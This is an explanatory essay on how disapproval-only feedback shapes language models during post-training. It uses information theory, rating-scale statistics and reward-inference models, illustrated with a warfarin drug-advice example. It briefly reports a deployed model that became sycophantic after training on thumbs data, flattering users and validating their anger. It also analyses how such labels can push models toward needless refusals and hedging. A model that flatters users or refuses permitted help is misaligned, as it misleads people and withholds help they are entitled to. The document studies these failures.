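# What language models learn when high-stakes domains get only disapproval

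## What coarse negative feedback is and why high-stakes domains receive it

Coarse negative feedback is a judgement that an answer was bad, without a reason, an indication of how bad it was, or a better answer. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, receive it during training as a disapproval label, such as a thumbs-down, a "fail" or a zero in a spreadsheet column. It matters most in fields such as medicine, biology and cybersecurity, where a wrong answer can hurt someone and few people can write a correct one. What a model learns from these labels depends on how the training method uses them to change its behaviour.

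### How judgements become behaviour

During pretraining, a language model learns from a very large collection of writing to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The pretrained model can continue a document but doesn't consistently answer questions. It learns to do that in post-training.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the three-step recipe that was standard around the time ChatGPT came out. The first step is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on about 10,000 demonstrations. These are responses that people wrote or chose as examples of what the model should say, and training makes them more probable. In the second step, people compare pairs of responses to roughly 100,000 prompts, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a separate model that scores responses to prompts. The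 third step is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

We can treat the model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. The reward model usually scores a whole response with one number, so the policy tends to receive only that number, even when the human judgement behind it was careful.

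Left alone, the last step can go badly wrong. A reward model will score any string of tokens, and strings that mean something to people are a tiny fraction of the total. Heavy optimisation can therefore end in nonsense that still scores well, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. Developers guard against this with a KL penalty, a training cost for moving away from the starting model. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has drifted from another; it is zero when the two are identical.) Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

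$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response, $r$ the reward, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. A smaller $\beta$ allows larger changes. The problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

$$\pi_{\star}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

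The formula multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then uses $Z(x)$ to rescale the results so that they sum to one. Adding the same amount to every response's reward has no effect, so only the differences between rewards matter. If one response's reward is a point higher than another's, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. The starting probability still matters, so a response that the starting model almost never gives needs a much higher reward than the others, or a small $\beta$, to become common. Real training only approximates this solution because the model learns from a sample of responses.

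*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes how post-training has changed a good deal since 2022. By 2024, open recipes often trained models directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model in that step, and then used automatic checks where answers can be verified, as in mathematics. Several 2026 systems first train a specialist model for each domain and then train one general model to match the specialists token by token. DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra each use more than ten specialists. Open-ended medical advice has no answer key, so a person or a model still has to judge it. If the judgements in one domain were poor, its specialist would presumably learn the faults in them, and the general model would then learn those faults from the specialist.

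### Feedback types, and what a bare label leaves out

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a model whether they can use ibuprofen for back pain. The model correctly answers that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding, but then mistakenly recommends naproxen, which belongs to the same family of painkillers and carries the same kind of risk.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines six forms a judge's feedback can take: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and descriptive preferences. It treats a yes-or-no mark as the simplest rating. Its experiments used simulated judges on simulated robots and driving tasks, so only the definitions, not the scores, carry over to language models. The table separates the disapproval label from other ratings and adds the written comment.

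| Feedback type | Example for the naproxen answer | Degree? | Reason? | Better answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval label | "Bad." | No | No | No |
| Rating | "3 out of 10." | Yes | No | No |
| Comparison | "The other response, which suggests acetaminophen, is better." | Only if the scale has steps | No | Only among those shown |
| Written comment | "Naproxen has the same bleeding risk." | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes |
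| Correction | The same text with acetaminophen in place of naproxen | No | Implied by the change | Yes |
| Demonstration | A pharmacist's own answer to the patient, written from scratch | No | No | Yes |
| Description | "Advice that adds any anti-inflammatory painkiller to warfarin is bad." | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| Descriptive preference | "Answers that name the bleeding risk beat answers that leave it out." | No | Yes | Only in outline |

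When feedback doesn't record how bad a response is, a fatal dosing error and a clumsy sentence can get the same mark. This also happens outside dangerous subjects. Lambert notes that some early projects asked people to compare responses on an eight-point scale, then reduced the result to a binary signal before training the reward model. For Llama 2, its 2023 model, Meta kept some information about how strong the preferences were by requiring a wider score gap between responses when the human preference was stronger.

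Losing the reason is worse, at least judging by evidence from related settings. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) trained a model to find a path through a grid with obstacles. With reward alone, the model got stuck answering "infeasible" for every grid. Written critiques helped it stop doing this. In one example, the critique pointed out that a specific downward move was allowed, and the model's next attempt reached the goal. Answering "infeasible" resembles a refusal, but a grid puzzle is very different from a clinical setting, and the reward marked success as well as failure.

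Reasons are also hard to collect. Participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of how people correct chatbots, often could not put the problem into words. One said, "I know what I want semantically, but I can't phrase it". A button lets that person register disapproval without explaining it, which makes feedback easy to give but leaves the reason unrecorded.

The third loss is the missing better answer. A disapproval label only makes the model less likely to give one response, so the model has to find an improvement among responses it already sometimes writes. A demonstration can raise the probability of a response that the model would hardly ever have produced by itself.

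### Why a domain might receive only disapproval

The usual explanation is that people can recognise quality they cannot produce, as readers can recognise the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose without being able to write it. Lambert treats this as a core reason why human comparisons work, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) groups it with other "generation-verification gaps", where checking something is easier than producing it.

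The gap is well documented, but it doesn't fully explain why feedback would be disapproval-only, since a judge who can spot a bad answer can often approve a good one too. In medicine, the reason may be that one visible flaw is enough to reject an answer, while approving it requires checking every claim. A pharmacist who sees "naproxen", for example, can reject the answer without reading further. This explanation is plausible reasoning rather than a finding.

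Raters also don't spot errors very reliably. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied an AI safety net for clinicians across 39,849 patient visits in Nairobi, and had two physicians independently rate 1,387 of the cases. Their agreement on whether an error was present ranged from 0.22 to 0.29 depending on the category, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A "bad" label on a whole clinical encounter is therefore noisy. Agreement can be far higher on a narrower task. Reviewers in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) reached 0.85 (on a related measure) when they passed or failed generated training items. *Deep Learning for Physicists* raises the further concern that raters may mark down a correct answer because they cannot follow it, which would most affect the most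 expert responses.

Expert time is the next constraint, and it is well documented. In *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a study of AI-drafted hospital notes, 75 expert judgements took 22.5 hours, or 18 minutes each. *Dense Clinical Contrasts* had ten reviewers check a 10% sample of its data, at about $2 an item. The final audit used binary quality labels, and the team revised or removed the items that failed. Scarce expert time therefore does push medical projects towards cheap labels on a fraction of the data. In that project, however, the labels were used to filter the training material, not as the training signal, and 94.8% of the reviewed items passed.

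Scarcity can also lead to more detailed feedback, so medicine does not have to rely on bare labels. The hospital-notes project got its training data from corrections to the drafts, with each pair showing a draft before and after editing. The researchers sorted the edits by type and built training sets that kept some types and undid others. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), a team collected 107 feedback entries on an AI agent inside a medical records system. Clinicians described specific problems, such as treatment plans that were too brief or statements attributed to the wrong speaker. After the team rewrote the prompt to distinguish patient, clinician and family, complaints about attribution dropped sharply.

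Another reason for giving only disapproval is that a good answer can itself be dangerous. A trainer can mark a response about growing a pathogen or carrying out a cyberattack as unacceptable, but a full and correct demonstration would put hazardous material into the training data. This explanation is plausible and fits how developers build safety signals, though the available examples only approximate disapproval-only feedback. Anthropic's 2022 harmlessness data, for instance, came from people picking the more harmful of two responses. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate safety reward model at Meta, designed to detect and penalise unsafe responses. Experts supplied comparisons for that model, so it learned from more than isolated marks.

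Liability is a similar explanation with less evidence behind it. It is a plausible motive, but not a documented cause. A doctor who writes out an answer has authored medical advice and may worry about who will rely on it, while clicking "bad" produces no advice. A hospital's lawyers might therefore prefer that doctors only click.

According to Lambert, thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks on single responses are among the most common ways to gather feedback from models in use, and some developers train on them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes using both signals to shape the company's models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that added a reward signal based on thumbs data. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within three days. OpenAI's early view was that the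 new signal, memory and fresher data had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

In that case, general users gave both positive and negative clicks. The medical feedback from the Nairobi study looks even less like pure disapproval. Clinicians rated 19,493 of 155,450 AI responses, and 94.5% of those ratings were thumbs-up. Only 1,069 were thumbs-down, fewer than 1 in 100 of all responses. The clinics used a general model with a tailored prompt and did not fine-tune it. A developer would end up training on disapproval alone by discarding approvals like these, or by building a product where people click only when annoyed.

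A developer's choice of which clicks to keep can matter a great deal. Han and colleagues built a reward model from approval instead of disapproval. They used a heart reaction that users gave to about 0.1% of messages, and counted every message without a heart as a negative. The model sometimes gave valid refusals low scores because users seldom give hearts to refusals. A model trained only on complaints could easily be biased toward refusals instead.

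*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving a chat model in production, reports that the ratio of positive to negative clicks differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could therefore predict clicks by recognising the use instead of judging the response. The team decided against using these models as direct targets for reinforcement learning. A reward model could take the same shortcut in a medical domain with a high disapproval rate (the share of responses that receive a disapproval label). By the formula above, a penalty that fell equally on every response to a prompt would cancel out, but a penalty on responses with medical detail would favour refusals, which contain none.

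### Five answers to one question

These pressures are easier to calculate in an example with made-up numbers. The warfarin question stays the same, and the model has five possible responses.

| Response | What it does | Starting probability | Disapproval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, specific and correct | Warns against ibuprofen, names the bleeding risk, suggests acetaminophen | 0.25 | 10% |
| B, specific with an error | Gives the same warning, then recommends naproxen | 0.30 | 60% |
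| C, hedged | Says some painkillers may interact with blood thinners and refers the patient to a doctor | 0.25 | 2% |
| D, refusal | Declines to give medical advice | 0.15 | 0% |
| E, excellent expert answer | Adds how long acetaminophen is reasonable, when to recheck clotting and which symptoms are urgent | 0.05 | 5% |

The rates assume a judge who looks for errors and does not punish unhelpfulness. Response A is correct but still receives some disapproval, because judges make mistakes and a specific claim gives them something to object to. Response B avoids disapproval 40% of the time because some judges won't know that naproxen is the same kind of drug. The 0% rate for the refusal, response D, is the most consequential assumption in the table, because a judge who also disapproved of unhelpful answers would give it a much higher rate.

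## How much information a disapproval carries

In the warfarin example, judges disapprove of response B (which recommends naproxen) 60% of the time and of response C (the hedge) 2% of the time. A trainer who collects 100 labels on C will see about two disapprovals and 98 passes, and could have predicted this beforehand. Labels on B are harder to predict, so each one gives more information. Information theory provides a way to measure this information and an upper limit on how much any yes-or-no label can contribute to training.

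### The most a yes-or-no label can convey

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) defines one bit as the information we need to decide between two equally likely alternatives. Each doubling of the number of alternatives adds one bit, so deciding among four takes two bits and deciding among eight takes three. In general, an outcome with probability $q$ carries $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, so rare outcomes carry more information than common ones.

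If judges disapprove of a proportion $p$ of answers, the average information in a label is its entropy:

$$H(p)=p\log_2\frac{1}{p}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

Entropy peaks at 1 bit when judges disapprove of half the answers. It falls to 0.47 bits at a disapproval rate of 10%, 0.14 at 2% and 0.08 at 1%. It is zero for the refusal in the example, which never draws disapproval.

These averages combine very different amounts of information. At a 1% disapproval rate, a disapproval carries 6.6 bits and a pass carries about 0.01 bits. Each disapproval is therefore highly informative, but someone has to review about 100 answers to get one.

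If a developer keeps only the answers that judges marked as bad, every row has the same label, so the labels have zero entropy. The only information left is in which answers were included, and to recover it the trainer has to know which other answers the judges read and let pass. In the Nairobi clinics, for instance, clinicians gave a thumbs-down to 5.5% of the responses they rated, or 0.31 bits per rating. Counting every unrated response as a pass lowers the rate to 0.7% and the entropy to 0.06 bits, but most of those "passes" only mean that nobody clicked.

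Entropy is also only an upper limit on what a label reveals about the response, because judges are unpredictable too. In the warfarin example, weighting each response's disapproval rate by its starting probability gives an overall rate of 21% and an entropy of 0.75 bits. An average of 0.46 bits of uncertainty would remain even if we knew which response the judge read, since some judges will miss the problem with naproxen. Only the other 0.29 bits reflect differences between the five responses, far less than the 2.15 bits needed to identify the response.

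### Ruling out one answer in a thousand

Suppose a question has 1,000 equally likely candidate answers, exactly one of which is right, and the judge never makes a mistake. A disapproval of one candidate leaves 999, so it carries $\log_2(1000/999)$, or about 0.0014 bits. A demonstration of the right answer carries $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits, which is nearly 7,000 times as much.

Each disapproval carries more information as fewer candidates remain. The first 500 together carry 1 bit, while the last one, which decides between the two remaining answers, carries 1 bit by itself. All 999 add up to the same 10 bits as the demonstration.

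Yes-or-no replies can narrow the possibilities quickly if each question splits them evenly. Someone guessing a number between 1 and 1,000 can ask whether it is above 500, and either reply eliminates half the candidates, so ten such questions are enough to find the number. Judging one response at a time is more like asking whether the number is 417, where a no eliminates only one candidate.

This result depends heavily on the assumptions, though. Most questions have more than one acceptable answer. If 200 of the 1,000 were acceptable, a learner guessing at random would need only about five attempts to find one. Answers also resemble each other, so a learner might take the disapproval of "naproxen" as evidence against every answer that recommends a painkiller in the same family, which could rule out hundreds of candidates at once. But the label doesn't give the reason for the disapproval. The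 objection could just as well be to the answer's tone, its length, or even its correct warning about ibuprofen, and a learner that guesses the wrong reason will rule out the wrong set of answers.

### What cutting a quality scale in two throws away

The 1,000 candidates were simply right or wrong, while real answers vary in quality by degrees. Suppose that a judge forms an impression of each answer on a continuous scale, that these impressions follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and that the judge disapproves of everything below a threshold. The correlation between the label and the impression then has a size of

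$$e=\frac{\varphi(c)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

where $c$ is the threshold in standard deviations from the mean, $\varphi(c)$ is the height of the normal curve at that point, and $p$ is the share of answers below it. The numerator is the size of the covariance between the label and the impression, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the label. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, used this formula to work out what researchers lose when they split a measured variable into "high" and "low" groups.

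Squaring $e$ gives the share of the variation in quality that a straight-line prediction from the label can account for.

| Disapproval rate | Entropy of the label (bits) | Correlation with quality, $e$ | Linear information kept, $e^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 64% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.58 | 34% |
| 2% | 0.14 | 0.35 | 12% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.27 | 7% |

Labels summarize the quality of answers fairly well when they split the answers evenly, but poorly when most of the model's answers are acceptable.

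Cohen also expressed the loss as a number of cases. A researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30 needs 84 cases with the full scale and 133 after splitting one variable at the mean. Splitting it a standard deviation from the mean requires about 130% more cases than the full scale. For weak relationships like these, the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to $1/e^2$, so a 2% disapproval rate would need about eight times as many labels as the full scale.

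A small pilot can easily miss this. In *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002) drew 10,000 simulated samples of 50 cases from a population with a true correlation of 0.10. Splitting one variable at the median raised the correlation in 4,126 of them by chance. With a true correlation of 0.50 and 300 cases, it did so in only 2 of 10,000. A hospital that tried thumbs-down buttons on 50 cases could wrongly conclude that they predicted patient outcomes better than detailed ratings did.

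The judge's errors add to the loss from the cut. Suppose the judge's impression of an answer correlates at 0.6 with the answer's true quality, and the judge disapproves of 10% of answers. The label's correlation with true quality is then 0.6 × 0.58, or about 0.35, so the label keeps only about 12% of the linear information.

Cutting impressions into pass and fail also makes judges appear to agree less than they do. If two judges' impressions have a correlation of $r$ and each judge passes half the answers, their labels have a correlation of $2\arcsin(r)/\pi$ (MacCallum and colleagues). A correlation of 0.40 between impressions becomes 0.26 between labels. This may explain some of the poor agreement between physicians in the Nairobi study, which measured agreement on whether an error was present, not on how serious it was.

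All of this assumes a bell curve. Cohen estimated that the correlations after a cut might be 1% to 15% higher in real data, and thought that only extreme departures from normality would change the conclusion. Medical answers might be such a case. If nearly all the answers in a set were fine and a few were lethal, quality would fall into two clumps and a yes-or-no label would lose little information. MacCallum and colleagues allow that a split could make sense when the underlying variable has two categories, but they want researchers to test for this instead of assuming it. An answer either recommends naproxen to someone on warfarin or it doesn't, but its overall quality is usually a matter of degree.

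### Why adequate and excellent answers look the same

MacCallum and colleagues illustrate the damage with four people spread along a scale, two on each side of the cut. The split treats the two people nearest the cut as different, though they are much alike, and treats each of them as identical to the more extreme person on the same side. Similarly, an expert answer from a model gets the same mark as one that barely passes, and two nearly identical answers on either side of the threshold get opposite marks.

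If every judge always applied exactly the same threshold, no number of labels could distinguish an adequate answer from an excellent one, because both would always pass. When judges are somewhat inconsistent, an answer close to the threshold occasionally fails, so its disapproval rate gives a clue to how close it is. In the warfarin example, the correct answer (A) draws disapproval 10% of the time and the excellent one (E) 5%.

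However, the difference between A and E is hard to detect. By a standard calculation, a trainer would need about 430 labels on each response to have an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Separating A from B, the naproxen answer, takes about a dozen on each. Collecting more labels doesn't fix the ranking either. The hedge draws even fewer disapprovals than the expert answer, so more labels would only make the trainer more certain that the hedge was better.

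Item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised tests, describes the same problem from the side of the test-taker. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of passing a question depends on the gap between a person's ability and the question's difficulty. *Item Response Thresholds Models* gives the information that one such question provides about ability as

$$I=p(1-p)$$

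where $p$ is the chance of failing (or of passing, since the formula is symmetrical). Here the model's answer plays the part of the person, and the judge's threshold plays the part of the question's difficulty. Information is highest, at 0.25, when the outcome is a coin flip. It falls to 0.09 at a 10% disapproval rate and to about 0.02 at 2%. After 100 labels, the estimate of an answer's quality would have a standard error of 0.2 in the best case and about 0.7 at a 2% rate, on the model's own scale. An easy exam tells a teacher little about the best students for the same reason.

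A graded question is informative over a wider range than a yes-or-no question because it has several thresholds, and different people fall near different ones. In *Measuring mind wandering with experience sampling during task performance*, Zanesco, Van Dam and colleagues (2024) analysed ratings from 514 military service members who reported 28 times during a task how far their attention had drifted, on a scale from 1 to 6. Reducing these ratings to "on-task" or "off-task" lost about 48% of the information, and the reduced ratings measured people precisely only within a narrow range.

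*An Empirical Examination of the IRT Information in Polytomously Scored Reading Items* (1993) found a larger gap. Reading-test questions with four score levels gave 2.1 to 3.1 times as much information as questions with two. This comparison is less controlled, because the four-level questions were not the same as the multiple-choice and short-answer ones, so some of the advantage may come from the tasks students were given.

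Another option is to keep the yes-or-no format and move the threshold. Samejima, in *Effects of Individual Optimization in Setting the Boundaries of Dichotomous Items*, tested this with simulated and real data, adjusting both the order of the questions and the pass mark for each person. The approach looked promising, especially when the test wasn't too short. For a language model, judges would similarly raise their standard as the answers improve, so that about half of the answers keep failing. With a fixed standard, the labels become less informative as the model learns to avoid complaints, even if it avoids them by growing cautious.

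### How much a finer scale helps

Judges can convey more information if they have more options than pass and fail, and the first few extra options help a lot. *On the Information Obtainable from Comparative Judgments* (Bürkner, 2022) gives a formula for the information that remains when people express a continuous preference in ordered categories. The paper is about comparisons between questionnaire statements, but the formula applies to any normally distributed impression, and with a single threshold it reduces to $e^2$. If judges use all the categories equally often, two categories keep 64% of the information, three keep 79%, four keep 86%, five keep 90% and seven keep 93%. Even with a judge who makes no errors, most of the benefit comes by the fourth or fifth category.

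The position of an extra threshold matters more when disapproval is rare. If judges fail 2% of answers, their pass-fail labels keep 12% of the information. If they also mark the best 20% as excellent, the same formula gives 58%. The extra label would recover just over half of what the pass-fail label loses, provided that judges can recognise an excellent answer.

Experiments and simulations with rating scales mostly show that the gains from adding categories level off. Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer (1985), in *The Effect of Number of Rating Scale Categories*, simulated pairs of raters using anything from 2 to 100 categories. Reliability was always lowest with two and rose most sharply from two to three. In one condition it reached 0.54 with seven categories and only 0.59 with 100. Even that small gain is probably overstated, because the simulation held the rate of exact agreement constant,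 and two real people would surely choose the same number less often on a 100-point scale than on a 7-point one. Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity*, also found little benefit beyond seven categories and recommended between four and seven.

With real raters, a two-category scale can perform only modestly worse than a longer one. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, had 149 people rate a shop or restaurant on scales of different lengths, then again one to three weeks later. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.88 for the two-point scale, 0.94 for the eight- and nine-point scales (the highest), and 0.90 for the 101-point scale. The two-point ratings also matched people's overall opinion of the place nearly as well as the longer scales did (0.83, against 0.87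 to 0.89 for scales with five or more points), and none of those differences was statistically significant. But each score combined five questions, so even the "two-point" score had six possible values, unlike a single thumbs-down on a medical answer, which isn't combined with other ratings.

According to Preston and Colman, the psychologist Wendell Garner suggested in 1960 that a rating scale yields the most information with more than 20 categories, while other researchers put the useful limit at six or seven. These positions may be closer than they sound, because extra categories can keep adding information, but too little to be useful. Garner's earlier experiment on loudness, which Miller describes, used up to 20 intensities, but listeners' judgements conveyed only 2.3 bits, enough to tell about five intensities apart without error. Across the single qualities that Miller reviewed, such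 as pitch, saltiness and the size of squares, the average was 2.6 bits, or between six and seven categories.

Giving people more numbers to answer with doesn't raise that limit. In another experiment Miller reports, people judged the position of a marker along a line. Some could answer with any number from 0 to 100, and others could choose only from the positions the experimenters used. Both groups conveyed about the same amount of information.

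Extra options can also add noise. Leonard Simms and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people a personality questionnaire, varying the number of response options, and University at Buffalo's *Strongly agree* (2019) reports that Simms doubted whether going beyond six would help much. Simms also prefers an even number of options, because people pick the middle one when they are unsure or want to be done. Viswanathan and Sudman (1992) point out in *Maximum Versus Meaningful Discrimination in Scale Responses* that a shopper who thinks of cereals only as high or low in calories can still spread them over a five-point scale, and a researcher may then read meaning into the gap between a four and a five. A reward model trained on such ratings could learn the same meaningless gaps.

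None of these raters was an expert judging a language model's answers, and Viswanathan and Sudman note that experts may make finer distinctions than novices. A pharmacist might distinguish more than seven useful grades of drug advice, or might reliably distinguish only "safe" from "unsafe".

People seem to convey more information by rating several qualities separately than by using a longer scale for one. Miller describes an experiment in which listeners rated tones on six properties, including pitch, loudness and duration. Together the ratings conveyed 7.2 bits, enough to identify about 150 different tones. Each added property contributed less than it would have alone, but the total was still nearly three times the average for a single property. A pharmacist who rated an answer's accuracy, completeness and urgency separately would probably convey more than one who gave it a single score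 out of 100, but would also need more time, and expert time is already scarce.

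## What a learner can infer from disapproval compared with other feedback

A disapproval label leaves the learner to infer both what was wrong with an answer and what the judge would have preferred. Other kinds of feedback leave less to infer, though how much less depends on who gives the feedback and how much they give.

### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. The learner doesn't know the judge's reward function, meaning the rule that scores each response. It therefore asks which reward functions would have made the judge's choice likely. The framework comes from robotics, where the learner scores paths instead of written answers, but the mathematics carries over:

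$$P(c^*\mid r,\mathcal{C})=\frac{\exp\left(\rho\,r(\psi(c^*))\right)}{\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\exp\left(\rho\,r(\psi(c))\right)}$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of options, $c^*$ is the option the judge chose, and $r$ is a candidate reward function. A click on a button has no score of its own, so $\psi$ maps each option to a response that $r$ can score. The judge's rationality is $\rho$. When $\rho$ is zero, the judge picks at random, and as $\rho$ grows, the judge picks the best option more reliably. To update its beliefs, the learner multiplies the prior probability of each reward function by the result, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

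In a comparison, the judge chooses between the two responses shown. In a demonstration, the judge chooses among all the responses they could have written, so the one they wrote counts as evidence against all the others. A correction is a choice among all the edits the judge could have made.

Disapproval is harder to translate. The judge has two options, approve and disapprove. Approval stands for the response that the model gave, $y$. Jeon and colleagues let disapproval stand for the response that the judge expected, $y_{\mathrm{exp}}$, which the learner may never have seen:

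$$P(\text{disapprove}\mid r)=\frac{\exp\left(\rho\,r(y_{\mathrm{exp}})\right)}{\exp\left(\rho\,r(y)\right)+\exp\left(\rho\,r(y_{\mathrm{exp}})\right)}$$

A disapproval label can therefore be read as a comparison between a response and an expectation that isn't recorded. This reading draws on evidence in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) that people judge a learner relative to how it currently behaves. A judge who expects very little from a model might approve of response B, which recommends naproxen, because it at least warns against ibuprofen. A judge who has come to expect the expert answer (E) might disapprove of the merely correct one (A).

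### Three explanations for one disapproval

Suppose the learner considers three explanations for the disapproval of B:

- Naproxen was the wrong drug, and the other four responses are acceptable.
- The model must not give specific advice about drugs or doses, which rules out A, B and E.
- The model must not answer questions on this topic at all, which leaves only the refusal (D).

Suppose acceptable responses score 1, unacceptable ones score −1, the response the judge expected scores 0, and $\rho$ is 2. B is unacceptable under all three explanations, so the probability of disapproval is 88% under each. The label therefore doesn't change the learner's beliefs, and more disapprovals of B wouldn't either.

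The table shows what the learner would believe after different kinds of feedback if it started out thinking the three explanations equally likely.

| Feedback | Options the judge had | Naproxen was wrong | No specific drug advice | No answers on this topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval of B | Approve, disapprove | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Disapproval of B and of A | Approve, disapprove | 6% | 47% | 47% |
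| Disapproval of B, approval of A | Approve, disapprove | 79% | 11% | 11% |
| Comparison: A is better than B | A, B | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Correction that turns B into A | All five responses | 91% | 3% | 6% |
| Demonstration of A | All five responses | 91% | 3% | 6% |

The comparison reaches only 50% because a judge who objected to both answers would still have to pick one, and would pick A half the time. The demonstration does better because the judge passed over the refusal, which either ban allows, and the hedge (C), which the ban on specific advice allows. The correction does just as well only if the learner assumes the judge could have edited B into any of the five responses. Jeon and colleagues also describe a simpler reading, in which the judge chooses only between the original and the improved version. The correction then counts as a comparison, and the figure drops to 50%.

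If the learner can get only labels, it should next ask for labels on A and C. A label on A would separate the naproxen explanation from the two bans, and a label on C would separate the ban on the whole topic from the other two explanations. If the judge disapproved of A and approved of C, the learner would assign 79% probability to the ban on specific advice. A label on the refusal would not help, since the refusal is acceptable under all three explanations.

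If naproxen was the real objection, approvals of A and C would confirm it, but a developer who keeps only disapprovals has discarded them. Every disapproval of A, B, C or E is at least as likely under a ban on the whole topic as under either of the other explanations. These disapprovals can therefore make the ban look more plausible but never less, unless the learner can also draw conclusions from the answers that nobody marked.

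A wider choice of feedback would help the learner even if the judge didn't use most of it. Jeon and colleagues give the example of telling a robot "Do not go into the water". The robot could obey by standing still, but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said that instead. Similarly, if a pharmacist had one button for "wrong fact" and another for "off-limits topic", pressing either would rule out the other explanation. A single thumbs-down button doesn't allow this inference.

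Jeon and colleagues extend the idea to the choice between types of feedback, which they call "meta-choice". Someone who switches a robot off instead of correcting it has implicitly judged that stopping it was better. A clinician who could have edited an answer but only clicked "bad" may have thought it couldn't be fixed, or may just have been busy.

### How the feedback types compare in experiments

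Most experiments that compare feedback types use simulated robots, and none of those described here tests disapproval labels alone. The closest equivalent is the emergency stop, where a person halts the robot without showing it what to do instead. A stop is somewhat more informative than a label on a whole answer because it shows when things were about to go wrong.

Jeon and colleagues had a learner infer how much a simulated person valued three terrain features from demonstrations, comparisons, or both. They used four grid maps to teach the learner and four to test it. The learner made ten queries, each time choosing the one it expected to narrow the possibilities most, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 different true reward functions. Demonstrations were the most informative at first, but their benefit soon levelled off, and comparisons then became better for fine-tuning.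 A learner that could use both ended up with a more accurate reward function than one with only demonstrations, and needed fewer queries than one with only comparisons.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal and proved part of it in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. They measured reward ambiguity, the volume of reward functions that still fit all the feedback. With five queries of a single type, demonstrations left the least ambiguity and emergency stops the most. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the least, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops.

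The proofs show that unlimited comparisons leave strictly less ambiguity than unlimited feedback of any of the other three types. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the teacher never makes a mistake and can compare any two paths. Comparisons can then rank every path, while a demonstration only shows that one path beats the alternatives from the same starting point. In the warfarin example, a demonstration of E shows that E is the best answer but not whether the hedge is better than the naproxen error, which matters for a model that can't reliably produce E. None of the three assumptions holds for real judges of medical answers, so the proofs are better evidence of why the types differ than of how they would rank in a hospital.

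Another of their theorems shows that even unlimited, error-free feedback can leave the reward ambiguous if it all comes from one environment, because some differences that matter to the reward may never come up there. For instance, if every question in a medical dataset came from someone on warfarin, no amount of feedback could show whether naproxen was also a bad suggestion for everyone else.

In one experiment, a game with lava, the learner did learn more from stops than from comparisons when the researchers picked queries at random. Avoiding lava was by far the most important thing to learn, and people stop a robot when it is about to enter the lava. Two randomly chosen paths seldom differ in whether they touch lava, so comparing them seldom teaches the learner to avoid it. When an algorithm chose the maps and queries carefully, every type of feedback led to perfect or nearly perfect behaviour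 on new maps, but stops required about 12 lava maps, compared with 5 or 6 for demonstrations. Negative feedback may therefore be quite effective where a single danger dominates, such as a lethal drug combination, if the judge objects only to that danger.

The ranking also depends on how reliable people are. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, simulated people with different levels of rationality, keeping each person's level the same across all types of feedback. Demonstrations were the most informative when people were highly rational, but comparisons were more informative when people made many mistakes. A careless demonstrator can choose any of a huge number of paths, most of which reveal little. With a comparison, the learner can pick two paths for which even an unreliable answer is useful.

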